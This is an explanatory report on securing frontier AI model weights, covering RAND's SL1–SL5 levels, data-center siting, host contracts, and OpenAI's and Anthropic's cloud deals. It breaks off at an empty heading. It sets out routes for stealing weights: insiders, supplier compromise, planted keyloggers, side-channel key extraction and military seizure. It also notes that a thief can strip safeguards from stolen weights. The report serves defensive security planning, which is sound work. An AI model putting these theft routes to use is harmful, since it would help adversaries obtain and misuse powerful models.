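# How data-center siting and compute contracts limit the later security of AI model weights

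## Why decisions about sites and contracts limit later weight security

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is mostly a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a cluster of computers repeatedly adjusts the weights using an enormous amount of text and other data. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company that trained it.

Model weights are stored on physical machines, so their security depends partly on which country the building is in, who owns it, what its walls are made of and who repairs the servers. Companies settle most of this years before a model exists, when they buy land, secure electricity and sign contracts for computing capacity. If they later train a model that a foreign intelligence service would go to great lengths to steal, they may not be able to make the site secure enough in time.

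The developer is the company that trains a model and owns its weights. If the developer does not run its own machines, the host is the company that runs them. Some hosts are hyperscalers, the few very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Many hosts run multi-tenant clouds, where customers share buildings, networks or even single machines. The host's technicians normally keep privileged access, meaning they can administer, repair or physically handle the machines that hold a customer's data. Lock-in here means that an earlier decision about the site, building, chips, host or contract makes better protection slow, expensive or impossible.

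### What a thief gains

Training a leading model costs far more than running one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At that rate, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Besides the weights, a thief needs only chips to run the model and its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an attacker may be able to infer it from them.

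Theft of weights is also permanent. A developer that serves a model over the internet can close an abusive account, add a filter or withdraw the model, but none of these measures work on a stolen copy. Whoever holds the copy can also remove the model's refusals and other safeguards, many of which are in the weights, and distribute the result at scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists this danger among the reasons for protecting weights in hardware.

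RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press coverage of a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This offers limited reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

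### Where the copies sit

A model in use exists in many places at once. RAND distinguished five environments that need protection: training, research on the trained model, the developer's internal use, publicly available service to customers, and installations that another organization runs on its own premises. A developer that serves customers from several data centers needs a copy of the model in each.

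Weights are also in more than one place within a single data center. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft by Yang Guo and Bennett Tomlinson of NIST, the US standards agency, divides a data center into four zones. The storage zone keeps models on disk. The computing zone holds weights in the fast memory beside the AI chips while the model runs. The access zone connects the site to outside networks, and administrators use the management zone to configure machines, storage and user identities. Privileged access to the management zone can therefore affect the security of every copy in the building, whoever owns the model.

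There are also copies of the weights that nobody planned to keep. RAND named backups, leftover training checkpoints and files that a researcher meant to delete. Lisa Thiergart (2025), co-lead of the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, said in her talk *Security* that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops, though she expected developers to move them back into data centers.

Frontier weights run to terabytes, which helps defenders. The think tank IAPS noted in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that their size makes them impossible to memorize and harder to smuggle out over a network than an idea or a few lines of code. Size helps less against someone with physical access to the machine, since a portable drive can hold terabytes.

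### Five levels of protection

RAND's scale runs from SL1 to SL5 and defines each level by the attacker a system can probably withstand. The levels are cumulative, so an SL4 system also needs everything in SL1 to SL3. The right-hand column lists some of the measures in RAND's benchmarks that concern the site and its machines.

| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Some measures at the site |
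|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | An ordinary cloud provider's data center |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Guards, entry for authorized people only, a visitor log |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Regular sweeps for intruders and hidden devices; dedicated machines for weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated weight storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, basic defenses against eavesdropping |
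| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, strict limits on hardware suppliers |

The step to SL5 is large. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker SL5 must withstand as comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, later wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such an attacker. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed informally that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well behind. Developers do not publish such ratings,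 so this is one informed person's impression.

The scale rests on judgment. RAND interviewed 32 experts, who largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Even so, the levels are on their way to becoming standards. NIST (2026) scheduled talks on a RAND SL3 standard and the SL5 draft for a July workshop on AI data center security.

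### Attacks that depend on place and partner

RAND listed 38 ways to get at model weights, in nine categories. Many work much the same wherever the servers are, such as guessing passwords, exploiting unpatched software, or training an imitation on a model's answers. Others depend heavily on the building and on the companies and governments around it.

Physical access is the most obvious reason. An intruder who reaches a machine can often get its data, even if the disks are encrypted, by leaving behind a device that records keys when a legitimate user next logs in. A cable with a hidden remote-control chip costs $180. RAND describes attackers who posed as night janitors at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank and attached keyloggers to its computers, and notes that any service with access to the room, including cleaning, could provide such an opportunity. Some attackers don't need to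 enter at all, because electronics give off radio signals, sound and fluctuations in power use. Researchers have extracted decryption keys from outside a room using $3,000 worth of equipment. Such leaks are generally too slow to carry terabytes of weights, but they can carry a key because it is short.

RAND's experts agreed that insiders are a significant risk at any organization. An adversary can bribe or threaten an employee, or train a candidate and wait for him to get hired, and it rarely has to reveal whom it works for. When a developer rents machines from a host, the insiders include the host's technicians and contractors, whom the developer did not choose and may have no right to screen.

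Attackers can also get in through suppliers. Thieves stole the financial data of 110 million customers of the retailer Target by getting in through the company that maintained its heating and air conditioning. A cloud host is also a supplier, and the ChaosDB flaw in Microsoft's Azure made it possible to take over customers' accounts remotely.

RAND noted that a state may also require a supplier's help by law or obtain it by secret agreement. Most of its analysis assumes a foreign state working by stealth. It warned that developers in countries whose intelligence services use state power at home will find their weights much harder to secure than the analysis implies. The local government could still obtain the contents of a data center that has every lock and camera SL4 calls for.

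Military seizure is the most extreme case. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country and held employees who resisted at gunpoint. In RAND's view, such an operation is not technically difficult for a state, and the deterrent is the retaliation that would probably follow. Soldiers who control a building also have more time than a burglar to work on its machines.

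RAND's experts disagreed little about purely digital attacks but a great deal about physical, supplier and human ones. Choosing a site or partner therefore locks in the risks whose size is least certain.

### The ceiling rule

A model is no better protected than the least secure party that holds a copy of it or operates a machine that runs one. This follows from a point RAND made about attack routes, that excellent protection of one copy does not prevent theft if a second, less secure copy exists. RAND cited a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held records on 17.5 million people, and Uber, which lost user data from backups in a less secure system.

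Take an imaginary developer that protects its own research cluster at SL4 and rents from three hosts. Host A also reaches SL4, Host B reaches SL3, and Host C reaches SL2. If all four hold the weights, then

model's level = min(4, 4, 3, 2) = SL2.

Raising Host A to SL5 changes nothing, while removing the copy from Host C lifts the model to SL3 at once.

The rule gives a ceiling, and the true position is usually somewhat worse, because each extra site gives the attacker another try. Suppose, with invented figures, that a determined attacker has a 2 percent chance per year of success against the developer, 2 percent against Host A, 5 percent against Host B and 20 percent against Host C, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one theft in a year is

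1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.80) ≈ 27 percent.

A perfect defense at Host A would reduce the overall risk only to about 26 percent, whereas dropping Host C would reduce it to about 9 percent. These figures assume that the risks at each site are independent. In practice the sites may share software and therefore flaws, but the weakest site would still account for most of the risk.

The rule applies only to copies that an attacker can use. An encrypted backup is of little use to a thief without the key. Similarly, confidential computing uses hardware features to keep data encrypted or isolated during use. It is meant to let the developer use a host's machines without having to trust the host's staff and software. RAND's experts strongly favored it, though in mid-2024 RAND did not consider it ready for production use.

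### What each decision fixes

A data center comes into being through a series of commitments, and each one narrows what later security work can achieve. In rough order:

1. Land and power fix the country, and with it the laws, the intelligence services and the armies within reach. They also fix how much ground there is for fences and guarded approaches. Electricity often drives the choice: IAPS expected energy and permitting constraints to push many AI data centers outside the West, where it considered them especially vulnerable.
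2. Building design fixes whether the rooms can block radio emissions, where people enter, and whether the most sensitive machines have a space of their own.
3. Construction fixes who had their hands on the cables, cooling and power equipment before the guards arrived. IAPS warned of tampering with such equipment before installation.
4. The choice of chips fixes which protections exist in hardware. Manufacturers have to include these before tapeout, the point at which a chip design goes to the factory, and a customer who asks later has to wait for another generation.
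5. The host contract fixes who administers the machines, whether other customers share them, what the developer may inspect and who pays for improvements. Thiergart and colleagues want buyers to write security features into their purchase contracts and pass their requirements down to subcontractors. A developer that left them out has to bargain for them afterwards.
6. Staffing fixes who holds privileged access in practice. Thiergart considered US government clearances too slow for the AI industry, and she doubted that frontier engineers would move to a data center in the desert.
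7. Training fixes where the weights first exist, and a very large model can run only where there are enough suitable chips.

The order of these decisions varies. A developer may sign for capacity before construction starts, and an owner may replace the chips several times in the same building. But the earliest decisions are generally the hardest to undo. A host cannot move a site to another country, but it can retrain or replace technicians within months.

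FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) pointed out that the threat to a data center grows with the capability of the models inside it. A developer can measure that capability only after training the model. By then it has made the other six decisions based on a guess about what it would need to protect.

### A latest date for the design

The deadline for that guess depends on when the security is needed and how long it takes to put in place. The SL5 Task Force wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. In their March 2026 draft, Thiergart and colleagues focused on measures that companies cannot add at short notice, and argued that keeping the option open required starting immediately.

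*Flexible Data Centers* (Brancucci, Cutler and Jenkins, 2025), a study funded by Google, gives a construction time of 18 to 24 months for a new US data center. *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026) gives similar figures for a 100-megawatt site: about two years in the United States, and about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates before the 2026 war with Iran. The latest date for finishing the security design is therefore the target date minus the construction time and any time for activation after the building is complete.

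The table allows 24 months for construction, starting only once the security design is final. The 24-month figure is optimistic because it assumes that an SL5 building takes no longer to build than an ordinary one. The last column is calculated separately, by subtracting from the target date the three to seven years that Brancucci and colleagues gave for a connection to the US electricity grid.

| SL5 protection active by | Design final, if activation overlaps with construction | Design final, if six months of activation follow | Grid request made |
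|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | January 2026 | July 2025 | January 2021 to January 2025 |
| January 2029 | January 2027 | July 2026 | January 2022 to January 2026 |
| December 2029 | December 2027 | June 2027 | December 2022 to December 2026 |

As of October 2026, a company that wants a new SL5 site at the start of 2029 has less than three months to finish the design. If activation has to wait for the building, the company is already late. An 18-month build would give it six more months. A wartime delay would leave it less time. With the six months that Just Security used as a fairly conservative assumption for the Emirates, the total is 28 months, and the design for a January 2029 site would have to be finished by September 2026.

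Power may be the tighter limit. Even with the shortest grid connection time in the range, a company opening a site in January 2029 had to request the connection by January 2026, so a company starting now would need a site that already has power or a supply of its own. Hardware security features for chips could take even longer, but Thiergart and colleagues say only that they take years to develop, which is too vague to calculate a deadline from.

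All these dates are for new buildings. Converting an existing one might be quicker, and Nevo wants the US government to study which facilities would be suitable. IAPS is less hopeful about adding security later. It says that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper, and that some features can't be added afterwards.

The main argument against treating early decisions as binding is that a developer chooses where each model goes and can keep its most dangerous one off its less secure sites. On that view, the developer needs only enough well-protected capacity for that model and can leave its other sites as they are.

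## OpenAI's exclusive cloud contract with Microsoft and what replaced it

OpenAI gave up most of its freedom to choose a cloud provider in 2019. On July 22, OpenAI (2019) announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it and would become its exclusive cloud provider. In the joint press release, Microsoft (2019) called the partnership "multiyear" without giving an end date, and said that OpenAI would move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure. The change was gradual, and SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that under the contract Microsoft would eventually become OpenAI's only source of computing power.

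An exclusive cloud contract can determine where a model runs, who administers the machines, and what rights the cloud provider has to the model. These terms can change separately. OpenAI has since regained most of its freedom to choose where its models run, while Microsoft has secured rights to those models through 2032.

### From one cloud to any cloud

Moving to Azure took well over a year. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) pointed to a change in OpenAI's public code labeled "move to azure" and dated December 2020, 17 months after the announcement. In the meantime, Microsoft had built OpenAI a supercomputer, which it described in May 2020 as one of the top five publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world, hosted in Azure, reserved for OpenAI and designed to train its models.

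In January 2023 Microsoft made a further multiyear investment of several billion dollars in OpenAI. OpenAI (2023) confirmed that Azure would remain the exclusive cloud provider for its research, products and API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the models. By then OpenAI was training all its models on Azure, so when it released GPT-4 that March, the weights were on a cloud it had chosen almost four years earlier.

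Microsoft first loosened the contract on January 21, 2025, when it gave up exclusivity on new computing capacity in return for a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI could then go elsewhere only if Microsoft declined to supply the capacity itself. Microsoft also "approved" OpenAI's building additional capacity, mainly for research and training. The word "approved" implies that OpenAI had needed Microsoft's permission to build its own site, however secure.

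On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement that ended Microsoft's right of first refusal. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services over an undisclosed period, which The Decoder described as Microsoft's compensation for giving up that right. Microsoft also supported OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation and held a stake of roughly 27 percent in the new company, worth about $135 billion. The API stayed exclusive to Azure, except that US national security customers could use it on any cloud.

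That remaining exclusivity soon complicated a deal with Amazon. The trade outlet Marketing Edge reported that Amazon agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and that Amazon's cloud, AWS, was to be the only outside cloud distributing Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses. When OpenAI announced new funding and partners, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that the October terms had not changed. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced new terms that let OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to an undisclosed total. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) reports that the share is 20 percent.

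The table separates location from rights, using the terms that the companies announced.

| Date | Where OpenAI could run its models | Microsoft's rights to the models |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Azure, once the move was complete | Preferred partner for selling them |
| January 2023 | Azure only | Use in Microsoft's own products and sale through Azure |
| January 2025 | API on Azure; new capacity elsewhere if Microsoft declined it; some sites of OpenAI's own | Use in Microsoft's products, under a contract through 2030 |
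| October 2025 | API on Azure; training and other products on any host | Models and products through 2032 |
| April 2026 | Any cloud, but products normally appear on Azure first | Models and products through 2032, no longer exclusive |

OpenAI therefore got out of its exclusive contract, but the first loosening came after five and a half years and the last after almost seven. By then, it had also committed to buying far more from Microsoft than it had at the start.

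OpenAI's other hosts in the United States include some of Microsoft's main competitors. Particle.news' *OpenAI Ends Microsoft’s Exclusivity as Musk’s Lawsuit Goes to Trial*, an aggregator's summary from April 2026, lists reported deals with Amazon, Google Cloud and Oracle. Amazon's chief executive said AWS would offer OpenAI's models through Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models. Such an arrangement can put a working copy of the weights in a second hyperscaler's data centers, where that company's staff maintain the machines.

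### Microsoft's rights to the weights

The most natural reading of the October 2025 agreement is that Microsoft's rights cover model weights. OpenAI divided its intellectual property (IP) into research IP and other IP. Research IP consists of the confidential methods for developing models, and it includes models meant only for internal use or research. Microsoft's rights to research IP last until 2030 or until an independent panel verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Model architecture, model weights and the code for running and fine-tuning models are not research IP, and Microsoft keeps its rights to them. The Decoder interpreted the terms the same way.

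OpenAI gave no separate end date for Microsoft's rights to weights, but they probably run through 2032, like its rights to models, because a model is of little use without its weights. A model that OpenAI never releases is harder to classify, because internal models count as research IP but weights in general do not. The commentator Lockwood also found the distinction unclear. OpenAI introduced the exception for weights with the words "beyond that", which suggests that it applies only to models outside the internal category. If so, Microsoft's rights last through 2032 for a released model, and until 2030 or the panel's verdict for an internal one.

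The difference matters because a model's danger may be the reason a developer keeps it internal. If OpenAI did this, Microsoft would still have rights to the model, but they would end about two years earlier.

The October agreement also extended Microsoft's rights to models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". Under the earlier contract, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, OpenAI's board alone could declare AGI, and Microsoft then risked losing access to later models. That term was useful for weight security because it would have let OpenAI stop sharing models at about the point where theft became most dangerous. Neither company has explained the guardrails, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could withhold a model from Microsoft on security grounds. In the April 2026 announcement, Microsoft mentioned neither the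 panel nor research IP.

There is good evidence that Microsoft has working copies of the released models' weights, not just a legal right to them. It sells access to the models through its Azure OpenAI service, and the FTC quoted its assurance to customers that they would be running "the same models as OpenAI". The FTC staff also cited a November 2023 interview in which Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, people, computing power and data to continue the work. Nadella was speaking during a leadership crisis at OpenAI and had reason to sound confident, but Microsoft could hardly have continued the work without the weights.

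Other hosts have obtained similar access. FTC staff examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic, and found that more than one of the three gave the cloud company access to core technology such as models, training methods or source code.

While Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, both companies had a claim to OpenAI's weights, but all the copies were in Microsoft's cloud. Each additional host is another organization with a copy. OpenAI can reduce the number of hosts by moving a model, but Microsoft's license applies wherever OpenAI runs it. Even if OpenAI trained a model at its own highly secure site, released it to a few customers from there, and never placed it on a rented machine, the public terms would still give Microsoft rights to that model through 2032.

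More companies could also obtain licenses. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI rewrite the deal* pointed out that a non-exclusive license leaves OpenAI free to grant comparable rights to other cloud companies. If it did, weight security would depend on each of those companies for as long as its license lasted.

### Who administers the machines

None of the announcements from 2019 to 2026 explains who may administer or repair the machines that hold OpenAI's weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) is the best public account of the technical side and describes the company's research environment as of June 2024.

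OpenAI had built that environment on Azure. Researchers signed in through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Access to storage containing weights required approval from more than one person and expired after a set period. Outgoing network traffic could reach only approved destinations. Private links connected the weight storage to OpenAI's environment, and users had to authenticate through Azure to open the storage.

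These are sensible defenses against a dishonest employee or a stolen password at OpenAI. They do less against someone with privileged access at Microsoft, because the identity service, storage and underlying machines were all Microsoft's. OpenAI did not describe what limits applied to Microsoft's administrators. OpenAI also depended on a single identity service, so a serious flaw there could have exposed every research copy at once. Azure's ChaosDB flaw was a failure of this general kind.

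A host's technicians and its other employees may both get close to a model. The FTC found that at least one partnership let one company's employees spend most of their time working in the other's teams. One company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. The FTC staff anonymized such findings to protect trade secrets, so this company may not have been Microsoft or OpenAI. Any developer with such an arrangement has possible insiders whom another company hired and screened.

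### What OpenAI says it needs

OpenAI published *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* in May 2024, while Azure was still its exclusive cloud provider. *Reimagining secure infrastructure* lists six security measures OpenAI would like. The last column of the table is an inference from what each measure involves.

| Measure | What OpenAI described | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
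| Trusted computing for AI chips | Weights stay encrypted until they reach an authorized chip that can prove it is genuine | Chipmaker and host |
| Network and tenant isolation | Sensitive systems can work offline, and no other customer can reach the weights | Host and developer |
| Data center security | Fortified buildings, constant monitoring, two-person rules, bans on carrying storage devices in or out | Host |
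| Audits specific to AI | Independent checks of the infrastructure against suitable standards | Host and auditors |
| AI for cyber defense | Models help to analyze security data | Mainly the developer |
| Resilience and research | Overlapping controls, and continuous attempts to break them | Everyone involved |

OpenAI could do little about the first four without its host. The most demanding requirement concerns the host's staff. OpenAI wrote that weights must not be accessible to unauthorized cloud engineers or data center technicians, or to attackers who steal those people's credentials or recruit them. To put this into practice, a contract would need to specify who is authorized, who screens them, and whether the developer can inspect records of their work.

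It is not publicly known whether any of OpenAI's hosting contracts do this, because the security terms of its agreements with Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle are not public. The announcements about Azure cover money, exclusivity and intellectual property. The closest they come to security is Microsoft's statement in the 2019 release that the new platform would provide a foundation for safe, secure and trustworthy AI. This statement does not commit anyone to a particular lock, audit or security level.

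The lack of published security duties is weak evidence that none exist, because cloud companies and their customers normally keep such terms confidential and a detailed list of defenses would help attackers. But OpenAI does publish security requirements for other suppliers. Its *Professional services security measures* requires subcontractors to keep an inventory of their systems, install security updates within set periods and use secure configurations. OpenAI may also require extra checks on subcontractors' personnel before they get access to confidential data or systems. Outsiders can therefore see more of OpenAI's security requirements for consultants than for the company that stores its weights.

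OpenAI has also published a security policy for its data center projects with partner countries, such as the one in the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI promises that no person or organization will gain access without its direct approval. It also reviews models before deployment, because some advanced models may present risks that are incompatible with certain sites. This commitment to place models selectively would reduce the need to bring every site up to the same standard. However, this is OpenAI's own policy, and the public part does not specify what a host must build or permit.

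Some of the measures OpenAI asked for were also not yet on sale. OpenAI noted in 2024 that early versions of confidential computing for AI chips were only just reaching the market, and that the equivalent technology for ordinary processors had had vulnerabilities. TechRadar's *The models are really devious* reported that OpenAI's hardware chief wanted secure execution paths in chips, equipment to detect abnormal behavior, and kill switches built into AI clusters. A host contract can require such features only in future machines.

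### One host or several

Using a single host helps security because there are fewer buildings, technicians and copies of the weights to protect, so the developer can concentrate its effort on one partner. The two companies can also design machines together, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their supercomputer, and reserve them for one customer. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for dedicated machines for weights, which a very large customer can get more easily than a small one. Microsoft also had a financial interest in protecting OpenAI, since a theft that damaged OpenAI would have reduced the value of Microsoft's shares.

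The drawback is that a developer with only one host has little leverage over it. If OpenAI had asked for better screening of technicians in 2022 and Microsoft had refused, OpenAI could not have moved its work without breaking the contract. There is no public evidence that this happened. Leaving is hard even without exclusivity. FTC staff described obstacles such as spending commitments, the cost of moving large amounts of data, and software that works only with one company's chips. They also quoted a cloud company that saw limited risk in building for its AI partner, because it could resell the capacity or use it itself. If a host can easily replace a customer, that customer has less influence over how the host runs its data centers.

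A shortage of AI chips makes this worse, because a developer that urgently needs them may accept a site with weaker protection, whether it has one host or five. In late 2023, developers told reporters they were waiting months to rent AI chips from the major cloud providers, and in July 2024 Microsoft said its AI capacity was constrained.

Using several hosts restores some bargaining power, but each one that receives the weights adds a way to steal them. A small calculation, with invented figures, gives an idea of the trade. Suppose a single host has a 5 percent chance per year of losing the weights. A developer that places the same weights with four equally secure hosts, whose risks are independent, is better off only if each host's yearly chance of theft is below

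1 − 0.95^(1/4) ≈ 1.3 percent.

Competition would have to make each host about four times as safe as the single host was. With two hosts, each would have to be twice as safe, which puts the threshold at about 2.5 percent. That is a lot to expect from bargaining, particularly when customers are also competing for chips, electricity and early delivery.

Using several hosts can also mean using several kinds of chip. The FTC staff noted that Amazon and Google offer the AI chips they design only through their own clouds. A developer that expands to both may therefore have to rely on different hardware protections at each. The ceiling rule then applies to chips as well as sites, as the newsletter author elsiejang1 argued in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*.

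A developer could use four hosts for its ordinary models but place the most dangerous one only with the host that offers the best protection. It could then bargain by threatening to leave, without having extra copies of its most dangerous model. Of the arrangements considered here, this is the best for security, and the April 2026 terms give OpenAI more freedom to adopt it than any earlier version did. OpenAI may now use any cloud, but the announcement does not require it to use many.

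Other contract terms can spread model weights more widely. FTC staff found that at least one developer had to offer the same models on its partner's cloud as on its own service, so it could not release a new model on its own service first. One cloud company had also sought equal availability across regions, which can require copies in more data centers. The study does not name the companies. Microsoft has stated that OpenAI's products go to Azure before any other cloud, unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said whether a higher security level counts as a necessary capability. If it does not, OpenAI would have to put a product built on its most dangerous model on Azure first, even if another host could protect the weights better.

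## Anthropic's weights on other companies' machines

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has split its computing among competing providers for years. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion in the company, which then spent much of the money on their cloud services, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom's most vital resource*. By late 2026 Anthropic had signed dozens of contracts with hyperscalers, data center startups, former cryptocurrency miners and SpaceX.

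Anthropic has also published a list of the attackers that its security should stop, which outsiders could compare with its hosting arrangements. In November 2025, a public dispute began over whether the list included the companies hosting its weights.

### Five large commitments

Anthropic announced five of its largest deals within six months. On November 12, 2025, it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centers with the British company Fluidstack (Anthropic, 2025). On November 18, it announced a partnership with Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia (Anthropic, 2025). On April 6, 2026, it added an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom (Anthropic, 2026), and later that month it expanded its agreement with Amazon. The fifth deal, announced in Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, covers all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis.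 Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) dates it to May 6.

The table uses the sizes and start dates Anthropic announced. Capacity is in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of electrical power, and 3.5 GW would supply all the homes in Chicago.

| Host | Commitment | First new capacity | Investor in Anthropic | Develops its own AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
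| Amazon | More than $100 billion over ten years, for up to 5 GW | First half of 2026, with nearly 1 GW by the end of the year | Yes: $13 billion so far, up to $20 billion more | Yes |
| Google, with Broadcom | 5 GW | From 2027 | Yes, since 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | $30 billion of Azure capacity, and up to 1 GW more | No date given | Yes: up to $5 billion | Yes |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion for sites in Texas, New York and elsewhere | During 2026 | None announced | No |
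| SpaceX | More than 300 MW, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips | Within a month | None announced | Yes, through SpaceXAI |

Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, gives firmer figures. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a commitment to Amazon of at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036. Anthropic had signed further agreements with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion in total and extending into 2029. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity.

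Many of these are take-or-pay commitments, which means the customer must pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter author thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic will spend $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft "regardless of actual usage".

Estimates of Anthropic's commitments vary with what they include. The Journal put its cloud agreements at around $450 billion over seven to ten years, most of it noncancelable. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* gives at least $417 billion since late 2025, and says that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that. The Indian Express counts $895.4 billion through 2045, including chips, and says Anthropic largely cannot back out of it. If Yeni Safak is right about how much is cancellable or only planned, Anthropic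 could still avoid up to about half of the $895.4 billion.

A take-or-pay contract doesn't stop Anthropic from removing its weights from a host's machines, but Anthropic would have to keep paying for the machines. It could use them for less dangerous models, but it would still need to find and pay for a more secure place to run the dangerous one, possibly while its revenue was falling. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's own customers can leave at any time.

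### How much Anthropic could shape its sites

Anthropic bought much of this capacity in a hurry. The Indian Express reports that it was running out of computing power in late 2025, considered deals for tiny amounts of it, and looked into converting old coal plants and factories into data centers. The shortage made it hard to turn down a site on security grounds.

Anthropic probably had the most influence over the Fluidstack sites. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described them as the first major data centers Anthropic had taken on directly rather than through a cloud partner. Anthropic said the sites were custom built with a focus on efficiency and that it had chosen Fluidstack for its speed. Its announcement contains no security requirements, though Anthropic may have specified some, such as guarded entrances or separate rooms for the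 most sensitive machines.

Anthropic had little time to specify the sites' design after it announced the project in November 2025. Brancucci and colleagues put construction time at 18 to 24 months. At that pace, even a site opening in December 2026 would have been under construction by June 2025, five months before the announcement. Either the partners had settled the design by then, or they were converting existing buildings or building unusually fast.

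Colossus 1 was already in use when Anthropic rented it. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said he was willing to lease it because SpaceXAI had moved its own training to Colossus 2. Anthropic expected access within a month. That may be long enough to change software, accounts and staff assignments, but not to shield rooms against radio emissions or replace 220,000 chips. Anthropic uses the site to serve Claude subscribers, so working copies of the weights have to be there. Anthropic did rent all of the computing capacity, so no other customer should be sharing the machines.

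Anthropic also uses smaller hosts. *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year contract with Volta, which had just launched. A company that new has no history of audits and incidents for a customer to examine, although its employees may have experience from elsewhere. *Reports* (Kobie, 2026) covers a reported six-year, $45 billion deal with another cloud company, Nscale, for 460 MW at a single campus.

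Anthropic says publicly that it adds computing capacity in democratic countries whose laws support large investments, and where the supply chain for hardware, networks and buildings will be secure. This rule guides the choice of country but barely addresses who may enter a building or administer the machines. The security terms of the contracts are not public.

The vast majority of the Google and Broadcom capacity will be in the United States, while the Amazon agreement adds capacity for running Claude in Asia and Europe. Anthropic said that customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need their data to stay in their own region. Rules that protect customers' data can therefore require copies of the weights in more countries.

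### Hosts that are also rivals

Four of the five hosts in the table develop AI models themselves. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) noted that developers and cloud companies were tying their models, chips and computing together "despite being competitors". Anthropic's prospectus, as summarized in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, warned investors that the large cloud companies could favor their own models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity. A host that can ration computing capacity also has less reason to agree to expensive security demands.

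Investment, by contrast, gives a host a reason to protect Claude, as Microsoft had with OpenAI. Amazon has the strongest reason, having invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft has less, since its stake in OpenAI was worth 27 times the maximum it agreed to invest in Anthropic. SpaceX has announced no investment in Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 Musk had called the company "misanthropic and evil", though he changed his mind after spending time with its staff.

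The companies that host Claude's weights have chips to run them and engineers who understand them, so they could use the weights themselves, whereas a burglar would first have to find a buyer. None of this is evidence that a host has tried to take the weights.

### Habryka's argument

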